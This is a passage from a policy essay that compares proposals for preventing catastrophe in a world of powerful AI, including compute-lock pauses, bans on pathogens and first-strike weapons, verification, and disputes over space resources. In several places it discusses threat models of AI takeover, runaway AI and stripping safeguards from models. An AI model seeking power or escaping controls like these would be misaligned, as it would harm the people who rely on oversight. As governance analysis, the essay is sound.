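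In software, defense will probably win for organizations that update quickly, and machine-checked proofs could make its advantage large. Confidence is moderate because this depends on companies fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them. Attackers are winning against organizations that do not patch (high confidence). Hospitals, water plants and small firms will be in danger for years unless somebody pays to replace their systems.

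In biology, attack has the advantage today, though confidence in this is only moderate because nobody has good evidence about how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. Clean air, backed by early detection and fast vaccines, could give defense the advantage against most airborne germs within a decade or so of serious spending. There is little confidence that these measures would stop the worst germ a skilled attacker might choose. Every gene order would therefore still need to be screened, and screening protects people only if every supplier is required to do it.

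AI is clearly more persuasive than human experts in conversations that people have agreed to have (high confidence). Defense seems to be holding for the public as a whole (moderate confidence), because attention is scarce, most persuasive effects fade, and a short warning halves them. Nobody can yet say with any confidence whether attack or defense would win if a much stronger AI spent months trying to persuade a few powerful people.

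## What do these proposals still forbid?

Each of the main proposals for replacing bans still involves a ban. For example, requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders makes it illegal to sell unscreened DNA. Some proposals include explicit bans. Others depend on a stated condition, and maintaining that condition would require a ban that they don't spell out.

Ammann (2026), in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, sets out the plan for a coalition of people and AI systems that would bargain for mutual gains and spend part of them on shared defenses. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, revises the work of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that the best society would be a framework for many different communities that people could join and leave freely. Ramsahoye asks what would stop one culture from absorbing all the others once AI is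 very powerful.

Drexler comes closest to stating a limit on weapons in a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), where he writes that mass defenses and verification together can "preclude the deployment of new offensive systems". The table compares his position with the others. The implied bans are inferences from what each plan needs to work.

| Proposal | Stated ban | Implied ban (inference) | Means | Enforcer |
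|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, *Coercive Cooperation* and *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* | New offensive weapons; making pandemic germs | Secret arms programs; gene synthesis that nobody monitors | Mass-produced defenses, structured transparency, AI that watches gene synthesis | Rival states check each other; no clear enforcer for gene synthesis |
| Buterin | "Risky forms of superintelligence"; most industrial AI computing during a soft pause | Industrial AI chips without a lock | Weekly signatures, random inspections | Three international bodies |
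| Ammann | None | Gaining a decisive strategic advantage | Shared defenses, verifiable agreements | The coalition |
| Krier | Agents that help with crimes; acts that risk catastrophe | Agents that obey only their owners | Criminal law, which overrides private bargains | The state |
| Peterson and colleagues | Coercion; takeover by a single AI | Switching on the monitors before rivals do | Automated monitors that watch one another | The monitors themselves |
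| Ramsahoye | Takeover by one culture; stopping people from leaving | Sealing a society off completely | Containment, exclusion, targeted interventions | A world democratic federation |

### Bans inside the assumptions

In a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler presents the end of new offensive weapons as a result of building enough defenses. He calls the term "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on about the same scale. He expects very unequal scales to become possible, so defenders could win by quantity even where attack is cheaper.

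That works only if something keeps the attacking force small. Suppose one unit of attack overcomes three units of defense, and two rivals can each build 400 units. A state that builds only defenses can stop an attack by 133 units. If its rival builds only offensive weapons, the state would need 1,200 units of defense. The rival would have no defenses, but a state without offensive weapons couldn't exploit that. In this example, the defenses work only if offensive weapons are already limited, so the limit is a condition of Drexler's plan as well as a result.

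Ammann states no ban, but says the plan fails if there is "an actor with a unilateral decisive strategic advantage". The coalition would therefore have to stop anyone who came close to such an advantage, even if they had broken no rule. Ammann hopes that good defenses and the benefits of joining will make seeking one unattractive. Nobody knows whether defense can win, but Ammann advises acting as if it can, because otherwise "there may not be much anyone can do". That is a sensible way to decide what to build but a poor reason to go without a fallback, because a ban is one of the few things that could still help if attack turns out to have the advantage.

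Krier is the most explicit about the need for bans. He compares the rules for AI agents to Russian dolls, with the law outermost, then the provider's terms, then the user's wishes. Even an agent loyal to its user may not help with fraud, hire a killer or buy materials for a bioweapon. If someone discovers a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, Krier wants the state to forbid its use, because no price could make the risk acceptable to everyone else.

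This arrangement fails if people can run agents that do not obey the law, and anyone who can strip the safeguards from a published model can run such an agent at home. The state in Krier's plan also governs only one country, while a recipe for ruin is just as dangerous in the hands of somebody abroad. He hopes that agents may one day help settle disputes between states, but his plan leaves open who would enforce the ban across borders.

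The monitors proposed by Peterson and colleagues would enforce "rules of voluntarism", which forbid anyone to force anything on anyone else. This covers conquest, robbery, bioterrorism and, on a strict libertarian reading, taxes. The monitors would also take "immediate physical action against malfunctioning watchers". The system could give whoever ran it first a decisive advantage, so its designers would have to commit publicly to switching it on everywhere at once. The plan therefore implicitly forbids any country to start early.

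### The soft pause

Buterin's 2023 essay asked people not to build dangerous kinds of superintelligence but proposed no particular way to stop them. In January 2025, he admitted that he had made only "vague appeals" and described a soft pause that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

He mentions simpler ways to prepare for a pause, such as requiring owners to register AI hardware and checking where it is. He gives the most detail on a plan in which manufacturers would add a small, trusted security chip to industrial AI hardware, the kind used in data centers, but not to laptops or phones. To keep running, the hardware would need a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no ties to any military. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret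 key can produce but anyone can check. If any signature was missing, the hardware would stop, so any one of the bodies could start a pause by not signing.

The same signatures would work on every device in the world, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running without keeping everyone's running. They might still try to pass signatures secretly to a favored army, so Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Governments exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and a law telling companies to shut down could include the same exception. Buterin's all-or-nothing design is meant to rule that out.

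Buterin's rule requires all three signatures, which makes a pause easy to start. If each body independently had a 5 percent chance each year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel, an unnecessary pause would begin in about 14 percent of years. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to below 1 percent, but an army could then keep its machines running through a real emergency by controlling two of the bodies instead of all three.

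The lock would also take years to become useful, because older chips don't have it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, the old chips make up half the stock after one year, 10 percent after a little over three years, and 1 percent after nearly seven. Governments would therefore have to start long before they expected to need a pause.

How long a pause would delay AI depends on how fast software improves. If better methods triple what each chip can do every year, a 90 percent cut in computing power delays AI by about two years and a 99 percent cut by about four. If AI researchers speed this up to a tenfold gain each year, the delays shrink to one year and two. Buterin's one or two years are therefore realistic only if software improves no faster than tenfold a year.

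He argues that the ability to pause would burden developers little until someone used it. It would also spare small countries and people's own computers, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending it to consumer devices. He expects a limit on hardware to stay useful longer than a rule about training costs, because computing power has mattered in every generation of AI. He thinks cutting a runaway AI's computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide who wins a fast-moving struggle between it and people.

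Buterin has kept to this position. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers, Buterin replied that it would be better to have a way to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent (Basu 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). According to CryptoRank's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he has also said that his past donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, does not mean he endorses its current politics. He fears that large campaigns could lead to authoritarian results or a worldwide backlash.

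### Limits on everyone or on one side

Governments already restrict AI hardware, mostly through export controls that stop rivals from buying advanced chips. Buterin objects that these controls assume "we" can be trusted and the other side can't. He particularly criticizes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept a limit on its computing power. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. If there have to be limits, he would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing".

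In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler gives another reason to avoid the race. He warns that if one power became confident of winning a decisive advantage, its adversary might see an existential threat and strike first. Aschenbrenner's plan would inevitably put the two powers in that position.

An equal percentage cut would preserve the leader's relative advantage. If one country has 100 units of computing power and another has 50, a 95 percent cut leaves them with 5 and 2.5, so the leader still has twice as much. The pause would give the weaker country time, but only a separate agreement could change the balance. The pause would also benefit anyone who had hidden unlocked machines. If a state secretly held 4 percent of the world's computing power and the pause left 6 percent in legitimate use, the state's share would jump to 40 percent.

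The larger drawback is that a pause would stop useful AI too. Hospitals and power companies increasingly rely on models in data centers to find and fix flaws in their software, and a pause would cut off all of these models in the same week. The more the economy depended on AI, the more reluctant the three bodies would be to stop signing. A pause is therefore most practical early, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest.

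It is also unclear whether anyone could trust the lock. Peterson and colleagues warn that governments may already have made chip companies install hidden "trap doors", and that no proof about software can protect against them. They describe a processor with a random layout in each copy, so that a trap door would either fail in most copies or show up under an electron microscope. They think nobody would adopt it, because it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary chip. Speed matters less for a lock, which would have to check only a few signatures a week, so a slow but trustworthy design might be good enough. The lock would still have to be able to stop a fast chip built without a random layout.

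### A test for what belongs on the list

The law punishes murder afterwards but doesn't try to prevent it by controlling kitchen knives. This section is about a different kind of ban, which stops people from preparing to do harm. Such bans are expensive and intrusive, so it makes sense to use them only where everything else fails.

The alternatives can be expressed in a formula. Let *n* be the number of attempts per year, *p* the chance that an attempt gets past the defenses, and *H* the harm that nobody can later repair or compensate. The expected loss per year is then

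*n* × *p* × *H*.

Abundance, bargaining and punishment lower *n*, defenses lower *p*, and rebuilding and compensation lower *H*. A society needs a ban only where the harm cannot be undone, defense cannot be made cheap in time, and the actor cannot be deterred or made to pay.

If someone tries to start a pandemic once every ten years on average, and half the attempts succeed and kill 100 million people each, the expected loss is 5 million lives a year. Cutting the frequency of attempts, their success rate, or the death toll to a thousandth of its value would reduce the loss to 5,000 lives a year. Cutting all three by 90 percent would do the same, so three partial successes can make a ban unnecessary even if none of them would be enough alone. The test is also stricter than it needs to be for cheap rules such as screening gene orders, which a government could reasonably require even if defenses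 were nearly good enough.

The table applies the test to five acts that the proposals are meant to prevent, and to one that only Ramsahoye wants to restrict.

| Act | Can the harm be undone? | Can defense be cheap in time? | Can the actor be deterred or made to pay? | Does it need a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an engineered pathogen | No | Not yet | Many could be, but not the apocalyptic residual | Yes, until defenses improve |
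| Deploying weapons that reward a first strike | No | No | Not if the strike prevents retaliation | Yes |
| Seizing resources | Usually | Often | Often | Only if the gain would become permanent |
| Seizing power | No | Disputed | Not if the attempt succeeds | Yes |
| Sabotaging verification | Usually | Partly | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, because the other bans depend on it |
| Spreading a culture by persuasion | Usually | So far, yes | Seldom | No |

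Seizing resources is the hardest case to judge. A court can return a stolen factory, but it can't reverse a seizure once the seizer's advantage has grown too large for any court to enforce a ruling. Whether incentives can prevent that kind of seizure depends on which conflicts remain when resources are abundant.

### Pathogens and first-strike weapons

Engineered pathogens still need to be banned because abundance and bargaining won't dissuade people who want destruction for its own sake, and the defenses are not ready. The ban therefore has to cover the steps toward making a pathogen, which in practice means unscreened gene synthesis. It could narrow if clean air made airborne pandemics impossible, because regulators could then relax their watch over airborne germs and focus on those that spread in other ways.

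These writers disagree about whether it is easier to stop the attack or survive it. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler relies on keeping anyone from making the germ. Peterson and colleagues call defense "much more achievable" than prevention, at least against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. They estimate that preventing a biological attack would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. Buterin's view is closer to theirs, since he relies mainly on filters, tests and vaccines.

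The evidence so far favors doing both. Screening is available now and clean air is not, but screening will miss some attempts. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, an older book chapter about nanotechnology, advises readers to expect somebody to eventually get around the rules and build new weapons. A ban on making such germs can therefore reduce the number of attacks that the defenses have to stop.

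Weapons that reward a first strike are forbidden for a different reason. The states that own them usually want to survive, so the threat of retaliation deters them, but that threat fails when a surprise attack could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Abundance doesn't help much either, since a government may strike out of fear of losing what it already has. A ban can be limited to weapons that could disarm a rival, leaving out submarine-based missiles, which suit retaliation.

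A defensive shield can be much more useful to a state that attacks first than to one that waits. Suppose a state has a shield that stops 95 percent of incoming warheads, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival launches first, 50 warheads get through. If the state launches first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, the rival can send only 100, and 5 get through. This is why Drexler asks for the "coordinated, verifiable deployment of defensive systems", and why Peterson and colleagues want everyone to switch on their monitors at the same time. Both plans would have to forbid a country from finishing its defenses much earlier than its rivals.

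*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes how the nuclear powers combined treaties to prevent the spread of weapons with deterrence and defenses such as bunkers and missile interceptors. Rival powers cooperated to maintain the treaties even while they threatened each other. They still needed the treaties despite deterrence, and proposals that rely on defense will probably still need some bans.

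### Seizing power

Punishment is a weak deterrent to seizing power because it falls only on those who fail. Someone with a 90 percent chance of taking over a country has only a 10 percent chance of being punished, so the better prepared the attempt, the less the threat of prison or war deters it. Compensation is useless once the new ruler controls the courts, and an AI that tried to take over might own nothing that a court could take. Abundance doesn't fully remove the motive either. Drexler acknowledges that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic".

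Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about whether defenses could stop a takeover. As long as nobody can settle this, this ban belongs on the list, because a wrong answer could mean a permanent loss.

It is hard to say exactly what a ban on dominance should forbid. A ban on methods such as coups, hacking and military attack would be familiar and fairly clear. But a company could also become dominant legally, by building better models and buying its suppliers. Ammann's plan seems to need a ban on dominance itself, which would cover that case. Enforcing it would mean taking power away from someone who had done nothing wrong, as competition authorities do when they break up a monopoly, and somebody would have to decide how large a lead is too large. Buterin avoids that question by proposing to limit everyone's computing power, whoever is ahead.

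Peterson and colleagues argue that if developers can control the first very powerful AI well enough to give it good goals, they can also prevent it from taking over, and should therefore spread such systems among many owners, with checks and balances. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing the best possible government. The argument is a good answer to developers who want a benevolent AI to run the world. But it does not address a developer who controls an AI and wants to rule through it, which is the case that most needs a ban.

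Enforcing a rule can create what the rule forbids. The monitors that Peterson and colleagues describe would hold a monopoly of force to prevent anyone else from having one. The three bodies in Buterin's plan would be less dangerous because they could only switch machines off, not command an army or favor one side. But one of them might threaten to stop signing unless governments did what it wanted.

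Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which would leave enforcement to the states themselves. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. This needs no treaty or world authority, and it treats every great power alike. But a rival has to notice the project in time and judge it correctly, and the sabotaged state may treat the attack as an act of war. Drexler's proposal relies on agreed inspections, so it is less dangerous if it works, but the rivals must first reach an agreement.

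### Sabotage of verification

Blinding an inspector's camera does little direct harm, and a technician can replace the camera the next day, but it belongs on the list because the limits on weapons and computing power all depend on detecting violations. By Drexler's numbers, a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, but the chance needed could rise above 50 percent if leaders value victory more highly. Sabotage that halves the chance of discovery could therefore make cheating worthwhile under an agreement that had deterred it.

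Defense against supply-chain tampering is partly possible. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler admits that checking the supply chain for monitoring equipment seems to require already-checked monitoring equipment. He thinks confidence can still grow from imperfect initial checks. If three independent checks each catch tampering 60 percent of the time, all three miss it about 6 percent of the time. This calculation fails if the checks share a weakness, for example because they all run on chips from one factory.

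Drexler would also let overseers withdraw access that someone had abused. But a state that cuts off inspectors may be responding to abuse or hiding a violation. An agreement would need to specify in advance which reasons justify withdrawal and how soon access must resume. Otherwise, a state could legally end verification whenever it wanted to cheat.

Verification is also hard to combine with the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. A state that expects attacks on its AI projects has good reason to bury its data centers and hide their locations, which also makes them harder to inspect. A government that wants inspections may therefore have to promise not to attack the sites they reveal.

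### Cultures and the right to leave

Ramsahoye goes further than the other authors and wants the world to restrain cultures that try to convert or conquer everyone else. If AI makes persuasion so powerful that defenses can't keep up, he thinks this containment will fail and the other cultures will have to resort to exclusion "(or even elimination)" of the expansionist ones. Eliminating a culture is much more drastic than anything else in these proposals, and the justification would depend on a judgment about how strong propaganda is.

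The three-part test doesn't currently support a ban on expansionist ideas. Most persuasive effects fade within months, and a few sentences of warning cut them by about half. People who change their minds can usually change them back. The ban on seizing power already covers cultures that spread by force. Governments would need very different evidence to have any reason to treat a persuasive culture like a pathogen, and they could very easily abuse a rule against expansionist ideas.

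Ramsahoye's other ban has a stronger case. Nozick's framework depends on people being free to leave, so Ramsahoye would protect a legal right to exit one society and enter another. If a regime locked its people in, he would allow "non-violent, strategically targeted interventions" to dismantle it. None of the other proposals centers on a right to leave. They are mostly about whether a state or company is safe from others, and a state can be safe in that sense while its citizens are trapped.

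This ban becomes necessary when defenses are strong enough to be used against the people they protect. In discussing what he calls the symmetry problem, Aaron Aggarwal points out that closing borders and filtering information protect a community from outside influence, but also trap its members and silence dissent. Airtight computer security that keeps foreign hackers out of a dictatorship would also keep out help for its opponents. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether societies can make their defenses selective, so that they stop attacks but not people who want to leave. Buterin's preference for defenses that no central authority controls would help, because a filter in someone's own house cannot be used to lock them in. Selectivity would be harder to ensure for defenses that only a state can run, such as border controls and national firewalls.

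## Which conflicts would abundance leave in place?

Whether a rich world still needs a rule against seizing resources depends on what people would go on fighting over. Drexler's argument works best when ownership is already settled, the parties can divide what they want, and each wants a limited amount. But nobody owns the minerals on the Moon, only one country can be the most powerful, two faiths may each want the whole of the same shrine, and some people have aims that no amount of wealth would satisfy.

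### Resources that nobody owns

Economists have a standard model of competition for a prize without an owner, which goes back to Gordon Tullock. Each party spends resources on the attempt, and its chance of winning equals its share of everything the parties spend. If *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each does best by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

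The table shows what this means for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two rivals would both do better if they held back. If each spent only 1, each could expect to gain 49. But if one then raised its spending to 9, it would have a 90 percent chance of winning and an expected gain of 81, so the restraint wouldn't last.

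Abundance doesn't reduce this waste, because a prize a thousand times larger attracts a thousand times more spending. Everyone may still end up richer than today, since two rivals for a prize of 100,000 would gain 25,000 each on average. The greater danger is that rivals must spend on the contest before the prize arrives. Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 units today, as in Drexler's example, but the winner of the contest gets all the growth. If they value each doubling of wealth equally, each would spend about 22 percent of what it now has when growth is 50 percent, and about 82 percent when growth is thousandfold. If both trusted a division agreed in advance, they would have no reason to spend any of this.

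*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how a race to colonize the stars might go. Small ships land at a star, build a colony, and send out more ships. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to land keeps it. Colonists who stop to enjoy their star fall behind those who use all their resources to move faster, and after enough generations the frontier contains only descendants of the fastest.

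Hanson concludes that, at the front of the expansion, an average of only one ship from each colony survives to found another. If two survived, colonies that gave up one of them for extra speed would take the lead. All the growth at each star therefore goes to replace ships lost on the way. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons" and leaves ash behind.

Hanson's 1998 result requires a great many generations and no ownership of empty stars. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that behavior at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a reply to the 1998 model, objects that ships able to cross very long distances would need few generations and limited resources, which leaves competition less time to shape the colonists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates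 that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy people could ever reach, to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. If this is right, nobody has to use up the shared resources of space to settle it, but whoever launches first could claim almost all of them.

Competition has forced changes that almost nobody wanted. Assadi's example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers gradually displaced foragers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi names three things that could stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defense.

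Defense helps less with unclaimed resources, such as empty asteroids, than the proposals require, because it protects only what a party already holds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems would be fairly easy to defend, so the first arrivals could keep them indefinitely, which makes getting there first more rewarding.

### A grab that makes nobody poorer

The same problem would arise much sooner inside the solar system, where the first country to collect a large share of the Sun's energy could outgrow all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still gets much of its power from that land. In space, one country might dominate the rest without fighting them or making any of them poorer.

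This is a problem for proposals guided by the Pareto standard. If one country takes the Sun's energy and the others keep what they have, someone is better off and nobody has less than before. Most governments would still object to living at that country's mercy. Drexler's stricter standard, under which almost everyone must strongly prefer the outcome, takes that objection into account. But the objection is about power, and even very large payments might not resolve it.

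People disagree about how decisive a lead in space would be. One commenter on the online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says a superintelligence on Earth would still be frightening even if they controlled a swarm of solar collectors with the help of human-level AI. A country with the better AI might win on Earth before the collectors were finished, but it would probably also be the first to build them.

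Space is vast but not uniform. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) describes a few places on the Moon where the Sun shines almost permanently. Some may be close to permanently dark craters, which would put plentiful solar power near valuable resources. The paper predicts disputes over these places and suggests that the state-led scramble for Africa may be a better guide to them than the American frontier, where small groups of people took the land.

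Growth can also use up a very large stock quickly. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that people use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth stays exponential. Once an economy has used one-eighth of a stock, three more doublings of its total use would exhaust the rest. At 3.5 percent annual growth, that takes about 60 years. If output doubles every four months, as Shulman expects, it takes one year.

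### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit and from building military bases on the Moon or other celestial bodies. It also bars them from appropriating any part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay in favor of keeping space a commons, lawyers dispute whether this clause binds private companies and whether anyone may own the minerals they dig up.

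The treaty leaves states more control than the clause implies. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) explains that the treaty requires states to oversee their companies in space and lets owners keep what they launch, so a state keeps jurisdiction over its equipment wherever it goes. A country can't own a peak of eternal light, but it can build a power station there, and nobody else can then use the same ground. Sunlight is an even harder case, because a ring of collectors around the Sun would occupy no land.

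Governments disagree about rights to space resources. The Guardian (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan license companies to extract them, while Russia and China defend space as common property. The American-led Artemis Accords set out non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. China and Russia have refused to sign them and are building their own lunar framework, according to The Space Review, an online magazine. Fewer than 20 countries joined a 1979 agreement to treat the Moon's resources as humanity's common heritage, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

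The Guardian also notes that nobody has a viable business plan for bringing space resources back to Earth to sell. That makes a grab for them unlikely for now, but the same obstacle wouldn't necessarily apply to an automated industry that used the materials where it found them.

Forethought suggests several rules for that situation. Governments could ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone used them. They could also agree now on limits that would apply only later, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Countries might readily agree to this because they would give up nothing today. A 1 percent threshold would not leave much time, though. If the space economy then doubled every four months while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would overtake the Earth's in a little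 over two years. Any member can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and such an economy would grow eightfold in that year.

Other suggestions are more modest. Any new space law could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Few officials would oppose it, since they don't expect such travel for a very long time. Forethought would also encourage governments to interpret the existing treaty as clearly outlawing "seizers keepers", the practice of letting whoever seizes a resource keep it.

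Nobody has a convincing answer to who should get what. An equal share for every living person leaves out future generations, and Forethought also asks whether some star systems should become nature reserves. It therefore suggests temporary rules that lapse unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the international satellite network, began under interim agreements in the 1960s, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a leading country could wait for the rules to expire.

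The division would probably favor the strong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that any bargain must reflect the parties' power, however unfair that seems. Countries that cannot launch rockets would do better to bargain early, while the leading countries still need their cooperation on Earth.

A rule against filling the orbits around the Earth with debris would be fairly easy to enforce. A country already established in space might do this to shut others out. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that a launch through those orbits now has about a one in 2 million chance of a mission-ending collision. Stopping ordinary launches would take around a million tons of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst altitudes, and shielding could make a blockade very difficult. Nobody can put thousands of tons into orbit quickly or in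 secret, so other countries would see a violation coming. Large solar collectors would be just as hard to hide, so a limit on them would be easier to verify than a limit on software or germs.

### Rank and power over others

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, stay scarce because their value lies in having more than other people. For example, only a tenth of a society's people can be in its richest tenth, however rich the society becomes.

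Many people say they would give up a lot for higher rank. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income. It is easier to give up imaginary money than real money, so the survey may exaggerate the effect. But people who reach the top of a government have usually competed for rank all their lives, and may care about it more than most.

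Growth can also make competition for rank more expensive. If two governments would each give a tenth of their income to be first, *V* in the contest formula rises with their incomes, and they waste more competing.

Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem, but the rest of his program partly addresses it. Rulers want power over a rival partly because it would make them safe and rich. Suppose a government values domination at 100, of which 60 is for safety, 30 for wealth and 10 for the satisfaction of ruling. If defenses already make it safe and abundance makes it rich, domination would add only 10, and a small risk of disaster would outweigh that. If the satisfaction of ruling is worth 60 instead, most of the motive remains. Strong defenses would still make an attempt less likely to succeed, whatever the motive.

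Rivals can also compete for rank without hurting anyone. During the space race of the 1960s, NASA's budget peaked at over 4 percent of federal spending, and the contest for prestige put people on the Moon. A rich world could afford many more such contests. But they would not satisfy a ruler who wants other people to obey, because obedience requires people who cannot refuse or leave. Ramsahoye's right to leave a society would limit that ruler's power more directly than any amount of wealth.

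### Things that cannot be shared

Money may not settle a dispute over a holy site, even between very rich communities. Suppose two equally wealthy communities each value a shrine as much as a doubling of their wealth. With logarithmic utility, each would pay at most half its fortune to get the shrine but would need a payment equal to its whole fortune to give it up. No price would be acceptable to both, even if both fortunes were a thousand times larger.

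People can sometimes share a site by taking turns. At the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, Jews and Muslims normally use separate parts of the building, and each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. Israeli soldiers enforce the arrangement, which followed a massacre of Muslim worshippers there in 1994.

Where taking turns is impossible, the parties could draw lots. War is itself a costly lottery. In Fearon's dispute over $100, a war that costs each side $20 is worth an average of $30 to each, while a coin toss is worth $50, so both sides should prefer the coin toss.

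After the toss, the loser has nothing, while a war would still be worth $30 to it, so it has a reason to fight. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that disputes over indivisible things are therefore really commitment problems, because the parties could always agree to a lottery if they could trust each other to accept the result.

Inside a country, the courts and the police supply that trust. In January 2018, election officials in Virginia settled a tied race by drawing a name from a bowl, and the draw decided which party would control the state's lower house. The losing candidate conceded within days. Rival countries have no court that could force them to accept such a result.

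Strong defenses could replace a court in some cases. If the winner of the draw takes possession and an attacker then has only a 10 percent chance of success, the expected gain from an attack is 10 percent of $100, or $10. That is less than the $20 cost, so the loser would accept the result. But a side that already holds the shrine behind such defenses has no reason to agree to a draw, since it would be trading near-certain possession for an even chance. So a lottery is best suited to things that nobody holds yet, such as the best sites on the Moon. A neutral party would have to hold an old shrine during the draw and then give it to the winner. Many believers would also think it wrong to gamble with something sacred.

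### Aims with no ceiling

People who want to fill the universe with happy lives, or with copies of themselves, may value the last galaxy as much as the first. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers it much harder for groups like these to find trades that benefit them all.

Two parties can still strike a bargain when one of them has unlimited aims. In Forethought's example of an even contest for 10,000 units, a party with logarithmic utility would accept any share above 100, while a party with unlimited aims would want more than 5,000.5. If there is one of each, both would prefer a split that gives the unlimited party 9,000 units and the other 1,000 to a contest. If both have unlimited aims, they want more than 10,001 units between them, so a deal is possible only if fighting would cause losses. If a contest would destroy a tenth of the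 prize, they have about 1,000 units to bargain over, compared with 9,800 when both have logarithmic utility.

Shared goals might leave more to gain from cooperation. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) finds that when two parties with different goals trade by adjusting their projects to suit each other, each can at most double what they get. But suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a private project a thousand times as much as a project they all like. If they all put their galaxies into the shared project, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. Each would still prefer that the others contribute. According to the paper, this is surprisingly hard to prevent through voluntary deals, and taxation would probably work better, but that requires a government over all of them.

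Where resources are unclaimed, a single party with unlimited aims can be enough to cause conflict. Suppose 100 countries each hold one unit, and 99 of them are content with that. If the last one doubles its holdings every year by taking unclaimed resources, it has 128 units after seven years, more than all the others combined, and 1,024 after ten. The other countries have to stop it or compete for resources they didn't otherwise want.

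Resources that already have owners are safer, because a party with unlimited aims, unlike the apocalyptic residual, still weighs what it would spend against what it would gain. Suppose a small country has 100 units of resources and a neighbor with 9,900 wants them. If one unit of defense cancels ten units of attack, the small country can spend 10 units on defense. The neighbor would then have to spend 100 units to win the remaining 90, so it would leave the country alone even if it wanted more. If one unit of defense cancels only one unit of attack, the small country has to spend half of its resources to deter the neighbor.

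Defense would not contain every such party. The neighbor may be willing to lose 10 units now to remove a future competitor. A group could also commit itself to doing something others find horrifying unless they paid it, as Forethought warns. Strong defenses would protect that group if it could carry out the threat on its own territory.

The counter-argument is that such parties would rarely need to attack anyone. If settling an empty star system takes 1 unit of resources and conquering a defended one takes 50, even a party that wants everything will take the empty ones first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, with around 100 billion stars in each. It also gives two reasons to expect attacks between stars to take a lot of resources. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances for little benefit, and defenders could surround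 their system with dust that would destroy any ship arriving at close to the speed of light. The paper notes that there is apparently no standard analysis of the question and that popular fiction usually assumes the opposite.

Travel time weakens the argument. A ship at 99 percent of the speed of light would need around a decade to reach the ten nearest star systems, and in that decade an economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold. A party growing that fast would run short of resources long before its ships could reach more, and its neighbors' resources would be much closer. Growing from using the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all of the Sun's light takes only about 31 doublings, or a little over ten years at one doubling every four months. Empty space might therefore prevent conflict among settled stars, but the first decades of growth would take place around a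 single Sun. Rivals there would need to agree on each one's share of its light before one of them had built most of the collectors.

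## Would the short list stay short?

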